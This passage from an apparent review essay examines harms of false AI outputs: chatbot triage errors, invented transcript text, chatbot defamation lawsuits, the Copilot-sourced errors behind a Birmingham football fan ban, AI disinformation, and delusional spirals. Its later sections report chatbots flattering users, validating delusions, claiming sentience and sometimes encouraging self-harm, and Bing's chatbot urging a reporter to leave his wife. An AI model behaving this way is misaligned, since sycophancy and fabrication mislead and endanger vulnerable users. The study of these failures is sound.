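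The comparison with clinicians somewhat favours the chatbot, because the clinicians could not examine the patients or ask their own questions. The study also took its correct diagnoses from participants' reports of what a professional had told them. Still, it is good evidence that better interviewing can reduce the first loss in the trial by Bean and colleagues. It did not test whether people understood the suggestions or made better decisions.

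### Missed emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its advice on how urgently patients needed care, using 60 written cases in 16 variations each. In 52 per cent of responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

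That figure comes from 64 responses to four written cases, which covered only severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care every time. The study therefore found a serious weakness in how ChatGPT Health handled two conditions, but the 52 per cent is not an estimate for emergencies in general.

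The format of the test also affected the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the system choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the four emergency cases to six other models. With the original format, 17 per cent of responses were not urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the figure was 21 per cent if the models had to answer with a letter and 50 per cent if they could answer freely. Every free answer counted as an error recommended same-day care, which the scoring placed one category below emergency care.

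In another of their experiments, with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they have not shown that the answer format caused its errors. Advice to seek care the same day may also come too late for a person whose breathing is failing. But if changing the answer format can more than double the measured rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, readers should be wary of any single percentage for that rate.

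Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a failure that had little to do with this scoring. When a man described suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same description, which had no bearing on his risk of suicide, the banner appeared in none.

### What people would otherwise have used

People also misjudge symptoms without AI. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites four studies in which lay people chose the right level of care 47 to 62 per cent of the time. It reports that a digital symptom checker chose the right level in 91 per cent of cases based on real patients whom an earlier assessment had sent to the wrong level of care. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that AI tools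 underestimated urgency in 2 to 17 per cent of assessments. None of the studies reported a serious injury caused by the tools, but those rates came from samples of about a hundred to under a thousand assessments, too few to rule out rare cases of serious harm.

There is also good evidence that people benefit when a chatbot prepares them to see a doctor. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with 2,069 patients. Some used a chatbot that took their medical history and wrote a report for the specialist. Their consultations took 3.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.4 minutes without the chatbot, and patients found communication easier. The specialist saw both the report and the patient, and so had a chance to notice a false statement in the report.

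In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Tan, Thompson and colleagues at Google compared an ordinary chatbot with one designed to prepare people for medical appointments. People felt prepared after 74 per cent of conversations with the specialised chatbot, compared with 57 per cent for the ordinary one. Everyone used AI, so the trial did not test whether either chatbot was better than a list of questions on paper. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so feeling prepared is weak evidence that the information was good.

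The case for chatbots is weaker when people don't see a doctor afterward. Someone who would otherwise guess might do better with a good model, but in the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used ordinary websites did at least as well as people who used chatbots. That comparison needs repeating with the models of late 2026, because their higher scores on medical tests are not enough to show that people make better decisions with them.

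### Invented words in medical records

Patients can also suffer from outputs they never asked for or saw. Many doctors use software that records a consultation and drafts the notes. If the draft contains an invented symptom or drug, the next doctor may rely on it.

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran OpenAI's speech recognition program Whisper on thousands of short recordings and found that about 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Nearly two-fifths of these inventions had harmful content, such as violence or false details about people. The recordings came from an archive of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder, so the rate does not apply directly to medical consultations. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that a medical note-taking tool based on Whisper deleted the original audio,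 so doctors could not use it to check doubtful passages.

Later products write a summary as well as a transcript, so they can leave things out as well as invent them. In a randomised trial that Lukac and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 238 doctors worked with one of two AI note-takers or with neither. One product cut its users' time on notes by about a tenth, while the other made no significant difference. Doctors using either product reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. Their reports cover only the errors they noticed, and a doctor who uses the tool to save time has less opportunity to notice errors.

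### How a model accuses a real person

A model can accuse someone of a crime even when no source does. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) mentions three cases from 2023. ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, that an American radio host had been accused of embezzlement, and that the law professor Jonathan Turley had been accused of groping students on a trip to Alaska. It attributed the last claim to a *Washington Post* article that does not exist.

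Sometimes the question already contains the accusation. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that Turley's name appeared in a list of legal scholars said to have sexually harassed someone. A model asked for such a list can fill it with names that commonly appear in text about American law professors, whether or not those people did anything wrong.

In other cases, the model connects the right person with the right event but gets the person's role wrong. The Australian mayor Brian Hood had helped to expose a bribery scandal, so text about him would contain his name near words such as "bribery" and "prison". A model that has learned this association may confuse him with the criminals.

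Private individuals are at risk because models have so little training data about them. When a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself, it produced a false story that he had murdered two of his children. According to the privacy group noyb, the story also included his home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Such details would make the rest more convincing to anyone who knew him slightly. The lack of data as an explanation fits what is known about language models, but outsiders cannot trace a particular accusation to particular training text.

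### Whether chatbots gossip

Krueger and Osler, philosophers at the University of Exeter, argue that some of these outputs are best understood as gossip. On their definition, gossip is when a speaker tells a hearer something about an absent person. It goes beyond common knowledge and usually implies that the absent person has broken some norm. It also makes the speaker and hearer feel close. A chatbot has no wish to bond with anyone, but Krueger and Osler say users can still feel this closeness because companies design chatbots to seem friendly and personal.

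The main example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter. In 2023 he described a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then restricted the chatbot. Later, other companies' models produced hostile comments about Roose, including a description of him as prone to sensationalism from Google's Gemini and a long attack from Meta's Llama 3 that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

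Krueger and Osler conclude that the accusations had spread from one system to another through training data. They call gossip between chatbots "feral" because no listener objects when a claim is too far-fetched. They also argue that its harm is social. Someone who eats rocks on a chatbot's advice is the first person harmed, whereas an absent person may lose a job or a flat because of gossip and never learn why.

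The evidence for the spread is weak. Krueger and Osler themselves say the likely route was the public discussion of Roose's article, and people wrote most of that discussion. They believe that nobody online had accused him of manipulating Sydney, but they did not search the training data, and readers of a famous article about a chatbot could easily have made that complaint. Two models trained on the same web pages can also produce similar opinions without either learning from the other. The question that Krueger and Osler quote, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose?", also invites a model to express feelings.

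Turley's case is a better example. In April 2023 the *Washington Post* found that Bing's chatbot repeated the accusation against him and cited his own newspaper article, in which he had explained that ChatGPT had made the accusation up. The false claim passed from one chatbot to another through a published denial and a search engine, rather than by building up unseen in training data. Neither case shows that false accusations grow more extreme as they spread.

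Gossip is still a useful label for the harm that opinions can do. Many damaging remarks about Roose were opinions, and a person usually cannot sue over an opinion. If an employer asked a chatbot about a job applicant and it described her as difficult, she might be turned down even though no one had made a false statement of fact.

### Defamation claims

Defamation law deals with false statements of fact that damage a reputation. In a typical American claim, the claimant must show that the defendant communicated such a statement to someone else, was at fault, and caused damage, though courts presume damage in some cases. Other countries have different rules. The cases below had reached different stages when their status was last known. The Chinese case concerned wrong information rather than reputation, but it is relevant to the question of fault.

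| Case | What the AI output stated | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host faced accusations of embezzlement | Court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state had sued a solar company | Federal judge returned the case to state court in January 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers had links to scams | Court issued a temporary injunction in 2026; Google announced an appeal |
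| A user v. an AI company, Hangzhou | Wrong details about a university campus | Court dismissed the claim |

#### A statement of fact

Mark Walters is the radio host in Krueger and Osler's list. A journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, but later produced a summary in which Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, had embezzled money from the group. Riehl had other material about the lawsuit, soon found that the summary was wrong, and never published it.

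The Georgia court decided that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because Riehl had seen ChatGPT's reply about the link and warnings that it could make mistakes. This reasoning depends heavily on what one well-informed reader knew. It would help OpenAI less if an employer with no other information had asked whether Walters was honest.

#### Publication

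A defamatory statement generally counts as published once one person other than its subject has read it, but chatbot answers vary, so a claimant needs evidence of what someone saw. That evidence is easier to get with search summaries. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that Wolf River Electric noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to the company's complaint, former customers said they had learned from Google searches that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government body had ever sued the company.

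The Munich court treated the AI summary as Google's own statement, unlike a list of links to other people's pages, because it found that Google's system had combined material from several websites into an answer that none of them contained. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) explains that the false claims appeared when someone searched for the publishers' names with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes a summary with one section on the features of the alleged fraud and another on what the reader could do about it.

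#### Fault

Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it had released a product that it knew could invent false statements. The judge rejected this, partly because it would make developers liable for every false statement, however careful they had been. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. The judge also treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

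Fault may be easier to show once a company knows about a particular falsehood. The Munich publishers sent Google a formal warning, but a search on 10 February 2026 still returned a similar summary. Under German law, a claimant does not have to prove fault to have a court stop a false statement, so an injunction is easier to win than damages. Security Management, a trade magazine, reports that the court also refused to give the AI statements the free speech protection that a person's opinions may have.

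Digital Watch's *When language models fabricate truth* states in one line that China does not hold developers automatically liable. In the Hangzhou Internet Court case, a chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus and promised him compensation if the information proved wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the company and that the user had to show the company was at fault. He could not, partly because the company had warned users about errors.

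#### Damage

Walters could not point to any financial loss, and the only person who received the statement did not believe it. Wolf River has a stronger case on this point because it can name customers who left and the reason they gave. Mealey's *Google’s Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Wolf River had claimed more than $24 million in a letter to Google. A court would still have to decide how much of that sum was due to the AI answers.

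An injunction can help a claimant whose loss is hard to measure, as in the Munich case, but only after the false statement has appeared and the claimant has found it. People rarely know what appears about them in a chatbot's answers to strangers. Wolf River found out because customers explained why they had cancelled.

### What a disclaimer changes

The Georgia judge considered OpenAI's warnings in deciding both how a reader would understand the summary and whether the company had been careful. This gives developers a reason to display such warnings prominently. The ruling does not establish that a warning is a complete defence, since Riehl also had other reasons to doubt the answer.

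A disclaimer is addressed to the user, but the person whose reputation is damaged is usually someone else. Walters, for example, never agreed to OpenAI's terms. If readers believe an accusation despite a notice at the bottom of the screen, the notice has not protected the person accused. Such a notice did not make medical students rely on ChatGPT any less, so courts that assume a general warning makes readers sceptical may be wrong.

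The same problem arises in health. OpenAI could point to its terms after the bromide case, but Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people use such services to decide how urgently they need care despite the disclaimers. A warning about the specific answer would be more useful, such as one saying that a substitute for chloride in a cleaning product may be poisonous in food. A company also cannot assume that customers should have checked a chatbot's answer elsewhere. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a discount.

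### Data protection complaints

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law, offers a different route. It requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate, and gives people a right to have mistakes corrected. People can complain to a regulator without showing that a false statement cost them money or that anyone believed it. Holmen could therefore complain even though he had found the murder story himself. The GDPR protects only living individuals, so it would not help a company such as Wolf River.

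Vienna-based noyb filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with the Norwegian regulator in March 2025. It had filed another in Austria in 2024, after ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block certain information about the person but could not correct the date. A model does not store a birthday in a record that someone can edit. Noyb argues that this is OpenAI's responsibility, and that a disclaimer does not remove the legal duty to be accurate.

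Li, Yi and Chen think that regulators put too much weight on accuracy. They argue that a more accurate system can encourage blind trust, and that an accuracy rule may miss answers that mislead through bias or oversimplification. Their point applies to distorted outputs, such as an answer that mentions a person's arrest but leaves out the acquittal. It is a poor objection to Holmen's complaint, because the murder in that answer never happened and adding context would not make the answer acceptable.

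ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen after OpenAI gave it access to web search. Noyb objected that the model might still contain the false information, which Holmen could neither see nor have corrected. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision.

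## False outputs used to support a story

Arve Hjalmar Holmen wanted OpenAI to correct the murder story because people might believe it. A correction helps readers who believed a false output and want the truth, but it may change nothing for people who accepted the output because it suited them. In the bridge example, the clerk would put the bridge back on the repair list, but the campaigner would still argue that the council wastes money on roads.

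The campaigner had reached her conclusion before she saw the output, so she used it to support a story. People tend to examine evidence less closely when they like the conclusion it supports, so she may have accepted a sentence she would have checked if it had favoured the council.

### A test for narrative use

One way to tell narrative use from reliance is to ask whether the user would have acted differently without the output. The clerk relied on the false sentence, because without it he would have listed the bridge for repair. The campaigner would have printed her leaflet anyway, so her use was narrative.

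Records are usually the only way to tell whether a false output led to a decision or was used to support one already made. Dates are the best evidence, because an output cannot have caused a decision that someone made before seeing it. How people react to a correction is weaker evidence. For example, Deloitte kept the recommendations in its report for the Australian government after removing the invented references, but those recommendations may have rested on sound work elsewhere in the report.

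People can rely on a false output that someone else used only to support a story. A resident who votes to cut the road budget because the leaflet mentions a clean inspection has relied on the false sentence, even though the campaigner did not. Much of the harm from narrative use happens this way.

The answer can also differ from one action to the next. Without the false sentence, the campaigner would still have printed a leaflet, but she might not have mentioned the Mill Road bridge in it. If the leaflet led readers to oppose repairs to that bridge, the output made a difference that the general question would not reveal.

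### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no away supporters in the ground. The city council's Safety Advisory Group had decided three weeks earlier that Maccabi's fans should not attend. It acted on advice from West Midlands Police that was based partly on material from Microsoft's Copilot.

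Two official accounts describe what happened. Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, gave the Home Secretary his preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) reports on a parliamentary inquiry in which the committee questioned the police twice.

The police had real grounds for concern. In early September they received intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. On 2 October a terrorist attacked a synagogue in Manchester. The police also remembered serious disorder by visiting Legia Warsaw fans in 2023.

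The force first planned for Maccabi's fans to attend, but changed the plan because of its assessment of the violence in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. On 1 October an officer discussed that match with Dutch commanders by video. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so Cooke's inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch had told him.

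| October 2025 | What happened | False material |
|---|---|---|
| 7th | Police briefed the group orally | One discrepancy, about burnt flags |
| 8th | A senior commander recommended that the group review away fans' attendance | None identified |
| 9th | The group's chair asked for a clearer rationale for having no away fans | None identified |
| 10th | The commander replied by letter | Several inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, with some of the material from an AI search |
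| 16th | Police briefed the group again, and it decided to exclude the fans | The briefing did not repeat the letter's errors |
| 24th | Police gave the group a detailed written report | The letter's errors and new ones, including an invented match |

#### The errors

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report. The police stated in the report that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match. An interviewee told the inspectors that the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

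The police also wrote that 5,000 officers had been on duty in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had deployed 1,200. The police described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into the river. The Dutch knew of one person who had ended up in a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The claim that fans had seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers came from a single report of an assault on one driver, although other taxis had been damaged.

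It is unclear how many of these errors came from AI. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query, but did not say which. The figure of 5,000 probably had a human source. The Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with an Israeli match in Paris, and the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the number a "professional assumption".

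The invented match gives no information about how Maccabi's fans behave. The other seven errors overstated either the disorder in Amsterdam or the part Maccabi's fans played in it. Careless mistakes would probably have included some understatements. The force had also reviewed official Dutch reports that contradicted several of its claims, including the one about the river. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already expects, had affected the force's assessment. The committee agreed and found that "evidence was selected partially in order to justify the ban".

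#### Applying the test

The invented match cannot have led to the original ban, because it appears in a report that the police wrote for a meeting eight days after the decision. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which is investigating the officers involved, has said that this report "underpinned" the ban. That can be true only of the group's later decision to keep the ban, which followed what the chair described as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

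The letter of 10 October is harder to classify because it came before the decision. The commander wrote it because the group's chair had asked him to justify a preference the force had already expressed, which suggests that he was looking for support for a conclusion already reached. However, Cooke points out that the false claims would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their final recommendation on 16 October. If the Copilot search happened before the force settled on its preference, the results could also have helped to form it.

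The police therefore used the invented match to support a story, and probably used the other material from Copilot in the same way. The members of the Safety Advisory Group treated the false claims more like evidence. Cooke found that the police had argued so emphatically that the group had little option but to agree. The committee judged the group more harshly, because the events in Amsterdam were on public record and the group could have questioned the police's account.

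All of this can happen without bad faith. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the police's recommendation, and the committee saw no evidence of a conspiracy, though it could not rule out political pressure.

#### What the false claims added

The police might well have recommended the ban even if their evidence had been accurate. On 16 October the group discussed several risks, including protests and disorder. But in public the force mainly blamed the behaviour of Maccabi's fans and left out the danger that local people might attack them. It told the inspectors it did this to avoid raising tension in the community. The false claims made that simpler story more convincing. The claims harmed the fans, whom the police presented as a threat when they were also at risk, and added to the damage the ban did to the force's relations with Birmingham's Jewish residents.

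After the Dutch police disputed the claims, Guildford told the committee on 1 December that he had no concern about his officer's account, and suggested that politicians had pressured the Dutch police to change theirs. He also denied that the West Ham match came from an AI search. He repeated the denial on 6 January 2026, but wrote six days later that Copilot had produced it. The committee accepted that nobody had told him this, but thought he should have found out. He has since retired.

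In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the full inspection called for strong checks on any intelligence that police produce with AI, and that West Midlands Police has banned AI from similar work. Such a ban would have kept the invented match out of the report, but it would have done less to stop the habit of accepting whatever made the fans look dangerous, which also let through human errors.

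### Fabricated scenes that fit a familiar story

Political arguments on social media reach large audiences. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 pieces of false content that the British charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. AI had played a confirmed or possible part in each. People had seen the 112 pieces tens of millions of times in total. Of these pieces, 71 involved politics, and 58 misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or thought.

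Thirty items supported one of two stories about the British government. In one, ministers were inventing new charges and fines while people struggled with the cost of living. In the other, they were taking away personal freedoms. Fabricated announcements included a £750 fine for using the heating after 9 p.m. and a limit of two flights a year.

People can share such material without believing it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe a long debate among scholars over whether communication mainly conveys facts or mainly expresses attitudes and beliefs. On the second view, someone who posts the heating fine may mean only that this is the kind of thing the government would do. A fact-checker who replies that no such fine exists would then be correcting a claim the person was not really making. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also cite a study of Twitter users by Mathias Osmundsen and colleagues,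 which identified political polarisation as the main psychological motive for sharing false political news.

A person can post an image as a symbol, and the next person to see it can take it as fact. A pensioner who sees the heating fine with no hint that it is a joke may turn off her radiators. Without the image, the person who posted it would still have criticised the government, but the pensioner would have kept her heating on.

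It is hard to tell how many people share false outputs to support a story without believing them, because counts of shares and views don't show what anyone believed. Belief seems to vary a good deal. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that, for 24 of the 112 items, too few people had believed the claim for it to do the harm it otherwise might have. Some of the accounts responsible for these claims described themselves as satirical.

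The people who make the images may not care about the story either, even though others use the images to support it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues note that users can earn money by posting about topics that attract partisans, whatever their own opinions. They cite an investigation by the BBC and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that traced anti-immigration AI videos to people overseas.

### Judging which false claims can do harm

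Fact-checkers cannot check everything, and most false claims do little damage. To judge which ones matter, the Full Fact study used a model that Peter Cunliffe-Jones had developed from 250 earlier examples of false information. The model has three questions, and a claim can do substantive harm only if the answer to all three is yes. The questions apply to the campaigner's leaflet as follows.

1. Would a person who believed the claim have a substantively false understanding? The answer is yes for an inspection that never took place. It would be no if the inspection had happened in 2018 and the leaflet gave the wrong year.
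2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular kind of harm? A few hundred believers might be enough to swing a local vote on road repairs, but not a national election.
3. Are the believers able to act on it, and might they want to? Residents with a vote can act. Readers in another country cannot.

To answer these questions, Full Fact's fact-checkers considered 14 points, including the size of the audience, how credible people found the claim, whether similar claims had appeared repeatedly, and whether it fitted a wider false narrative or conspiracy theory. The model also requires evidence that similar claims have done similar harm before. Harm means a verifiable injury to someone's interests, so a moment of anger or a false belief with no consequences does not count. The harm may follow directly from one claim or build up as people see many like it.

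By this standard, 46 of the 112 items had the potential to cause substantive harm and 66 had little or none. Of the 66, 17 were only narrowly inaccurate, 19 concerned trivial topics and 24 had too few believers. The other six had believers who lacked the means or the motive to act.

#### Why fit with a story cuts both ways

A claim that fits a familiar story is easier to believe and adds to the effect of earlier claims, so it makes sense for the model to include this fit. But the same fit can reduce the difference that any single claim makes. If most people who believe the post about the heating fine already thought the government was greedy, removing the post would barely change their opinion. The model estimates whether belief in a claim could lead to harm. It does not estimate whether the same people would have done the same thing without the claim, which is what distinguishes narrative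 use from reliance.

Researchers disagree about how much false information changes behaviour. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe one school that credits it with swinging elections, another that finds little or no effect beyond the false belief itself, and a third, closest to their own approach, that expects particular claims to have effects in particular circumstances. The use of false claims to support a story helps explain why the second school finds so little effect, because a study that measures changed votes will miss people who already agreed with the claim.

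The figure of 46 is a judgement about what could happen, not a count of injuries. Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking, so the 112 items are not a random sample, and the harmful share of two-fifths may not apply to AI fakes in general. Full Fact was unequivocal about AI's involvement in only 33 cases and considered it almost certain in another 13. An independent study of the model also warned that different users might reach inconsistent answers, so the team reviewed its own results.

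Only two of the 112 items were text from a chatbot. This is probably because fact-checkers look at what spreads in public, such as fabricated videos, and a chatbot's answer usually has only one reader.

### How agreement can build a delusion

Some people use a chatbot to support a story about themselves. The story may be a delusion, which is a belief that a person keeps despite the evidence against it, for example that strangers are spying on them or that they have a divine mission. A chatbot can strengthen a delusion by agreeing with it, even if it invents little.

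*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, describes how false outputs can come to support a story over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. The user begins with a suspicion, perhaps about a colleague's behaviour or a technical glitch, and asks for an opinion. The chatbot treats the event as significant, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED". The user takes the reply as proof and returns with another event, now described as part of a plot. The list of suspects may grow to include family members, employers and intelligence services. Eventually the user can fit anything into the story, taking even an ordinary day as evidence that the conspirators are hiding well.

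*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations about supposed discoveries. The chatbot rephrased the user's idea, extended it a little, and told the user that the idea was unique and had grand implications. Each reply gave the user a slightly larger idea to bring to the next message.

Some simple arithmetic shows how repeated agreement can mislead a fairly sensible person. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that his colleagues are following him. He tells a chatbot about a series of coincidences, and each time it agrees that they look suspicious. He assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if his colleagues really are following him as if they are not. Each agreement then doubles the odds, so after n of them

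odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 2ⁿ

After five agreements, the odds are about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63 per cent. After seven, it is 87 per cent. But if the chatbot would have agreed whatever the truth was, its replies are not evidence, and he should still put the probability at 5 per cent. His mistake is to treat the replies as independent evidence when the chatbot is sycophantic, as models trained on users' approval tend to be.

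This begins as narrative use because the man was already suspicious, but it can turn into reliance. By the seventh reply he may take steps he would not have taken on a suspicion of 5 per cent, such as confronting a colleague or leaving his job.

### Reports, chat logs and ordinary conversations

#### Accounts from users and their families

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm to mental health that people linked to chatbots. Just over half came from the users and the rest from relatives, partners, friends and others. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected the accounts through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. A pair of raters with clinical experience coded each account.

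Morrin and colleagues found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of 185 accounts. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme, which appeared in 47 accounts, was that the AI was conscious. Grandiose beliefs were more common than beliefs about persecution, which they suggest might reflect the chatbots' flattery. Of all 185 accounts, more than half mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breaking down, and about one in six mentioned losing a job. Four described a death by suicide.

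Everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, so the study cannot show how common such harm is. Nobody verified the accounts or the diagnoses. The accounts were often brief, and the raters agreed only moderately on whether a delusion was present. The figure of 50 may be too low, since a relative who never saw the conversation could not report what the chatbot had written.

#### Chat logs

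Moore and colleagues analyzed chat logs provided by 19 people who reported psychological harm, or by their families. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers wrote 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, and had a language model apply them to every message.

More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2 per cent it misrepresented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages.

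The chatbots also responded unreliably to people in danger. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

These percentages describe 19 unusual cases. Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no evidence of delusions and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Flattery and romantic role-play also occur in harmless conversations, so their presence in the logs does not show that they caused the harm. The labelling model agreed with the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time in a test sample, and did much worse on some codes. Where the researchers could identify the chat model, it was usually GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but the newer GPT-5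 also showed sycophancy.

Many of the 19 came through the Human Line Project, and some of them may also appear among the 185 accounts, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

#### Ordinary use

Sharma and colleagues had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, rather than starting with people who had reported harm. They found that about one in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had a severe potential for "reality distortion", meaning that the chatbot had confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

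In conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion, the most common cause was sycophantic agreement with what the user already believed. The next most common was unjustified precision about things nobody could know, and fabrication was less common. The most frequent subject was what other people were thinking, as when a chatbot declared that someone's partner was clearly a narcissist. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average.

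This is the best of the three studies for judging how often the problem arises in normal use, but it measures how a conversation might affect someone rather than whether it did. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Sharma and colleagues think the true figure is higher, because people rarely return to a chatbot to report what happened.

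The rate is also a share of conversations, not of people. The 19 users in the chat-log study had about 250 conversations each, so a few people in a spiral could account for many of the severe cases. But one in 1,300 conversations could also mean a much larger share of users over a year. The sample covers one week on the consumer service of Anthropic, which employed several of the researchers. Other chatbots may be better or worse, and Anthropic has since replaced the models involved.

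### Whether chatbots cause delusions

The dispute over these cases is about whether the person would have become deluded without the chatbot, which is the test for narrative use.

There are good reasons to think that many of these users would have had delusions without a chatbot. People had delusions about technology long before chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them through invisible wires. A person who is becoming unwell may also turn to a chatbot because friends have started to object, in which case the long conversations are a symptom. Sharma and colleagues found that users most often sought out the distorted claims and built on them.

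Of the 185 accounts, 32 per cent mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but this figure may be too low because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses. Among users who wrote their own accounts, 55 per cent mentioned one. Only 8 per cent of those users mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, so most had no known history of the kind of illness that usually involves delusions.

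The case for causation starts with those people. In 45 per cent of all the accounts, the raters suspected a first episode of mental illness, while 11 per cent described an existing illness getting worse. But the raters often disagreed about what counted as a first episode, and relatives may not know about earlier ones. One person in the chat-log study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation by Kartik Chandra and colleagues in which a sycophantic chatbot led even an ideally rational user into a delusional spiral. The simulation shows that this mechanism is possible but doesn't measure how often it operates.

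Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained the ability to remember earlier chats. Morrin and colleagues mention both changes but note that the number of chatbot users was also growing. The support group began collecting accounts in August, which may have favoured recent cases.

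The two explanations are compatible. A person can be vulnerable before using a chatbot and still have stayed well without it. Moore and colleagues refer to psychological models of psychosis in which an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion if other people accept it uncritically than if they test it against reality. A friend who hears about the suspicious colleague will eventually ask for proof or change the subject, while a sycophantic chatbot will agree at any hour. On this account, the chatbot helps make an existing idea worse, which seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far.

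Neither Morrin and colleagues nor Moore and colleagues claim to have shown causation, and both call for studies that follow people over time. Such a study would need to record users' beliefs before they became heavily involved with a chatbot. It could then compare people whose chatbot usually agreed with them to those whose chatbot more often asked how they knew.

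## Real evidence dismissed as AI-made

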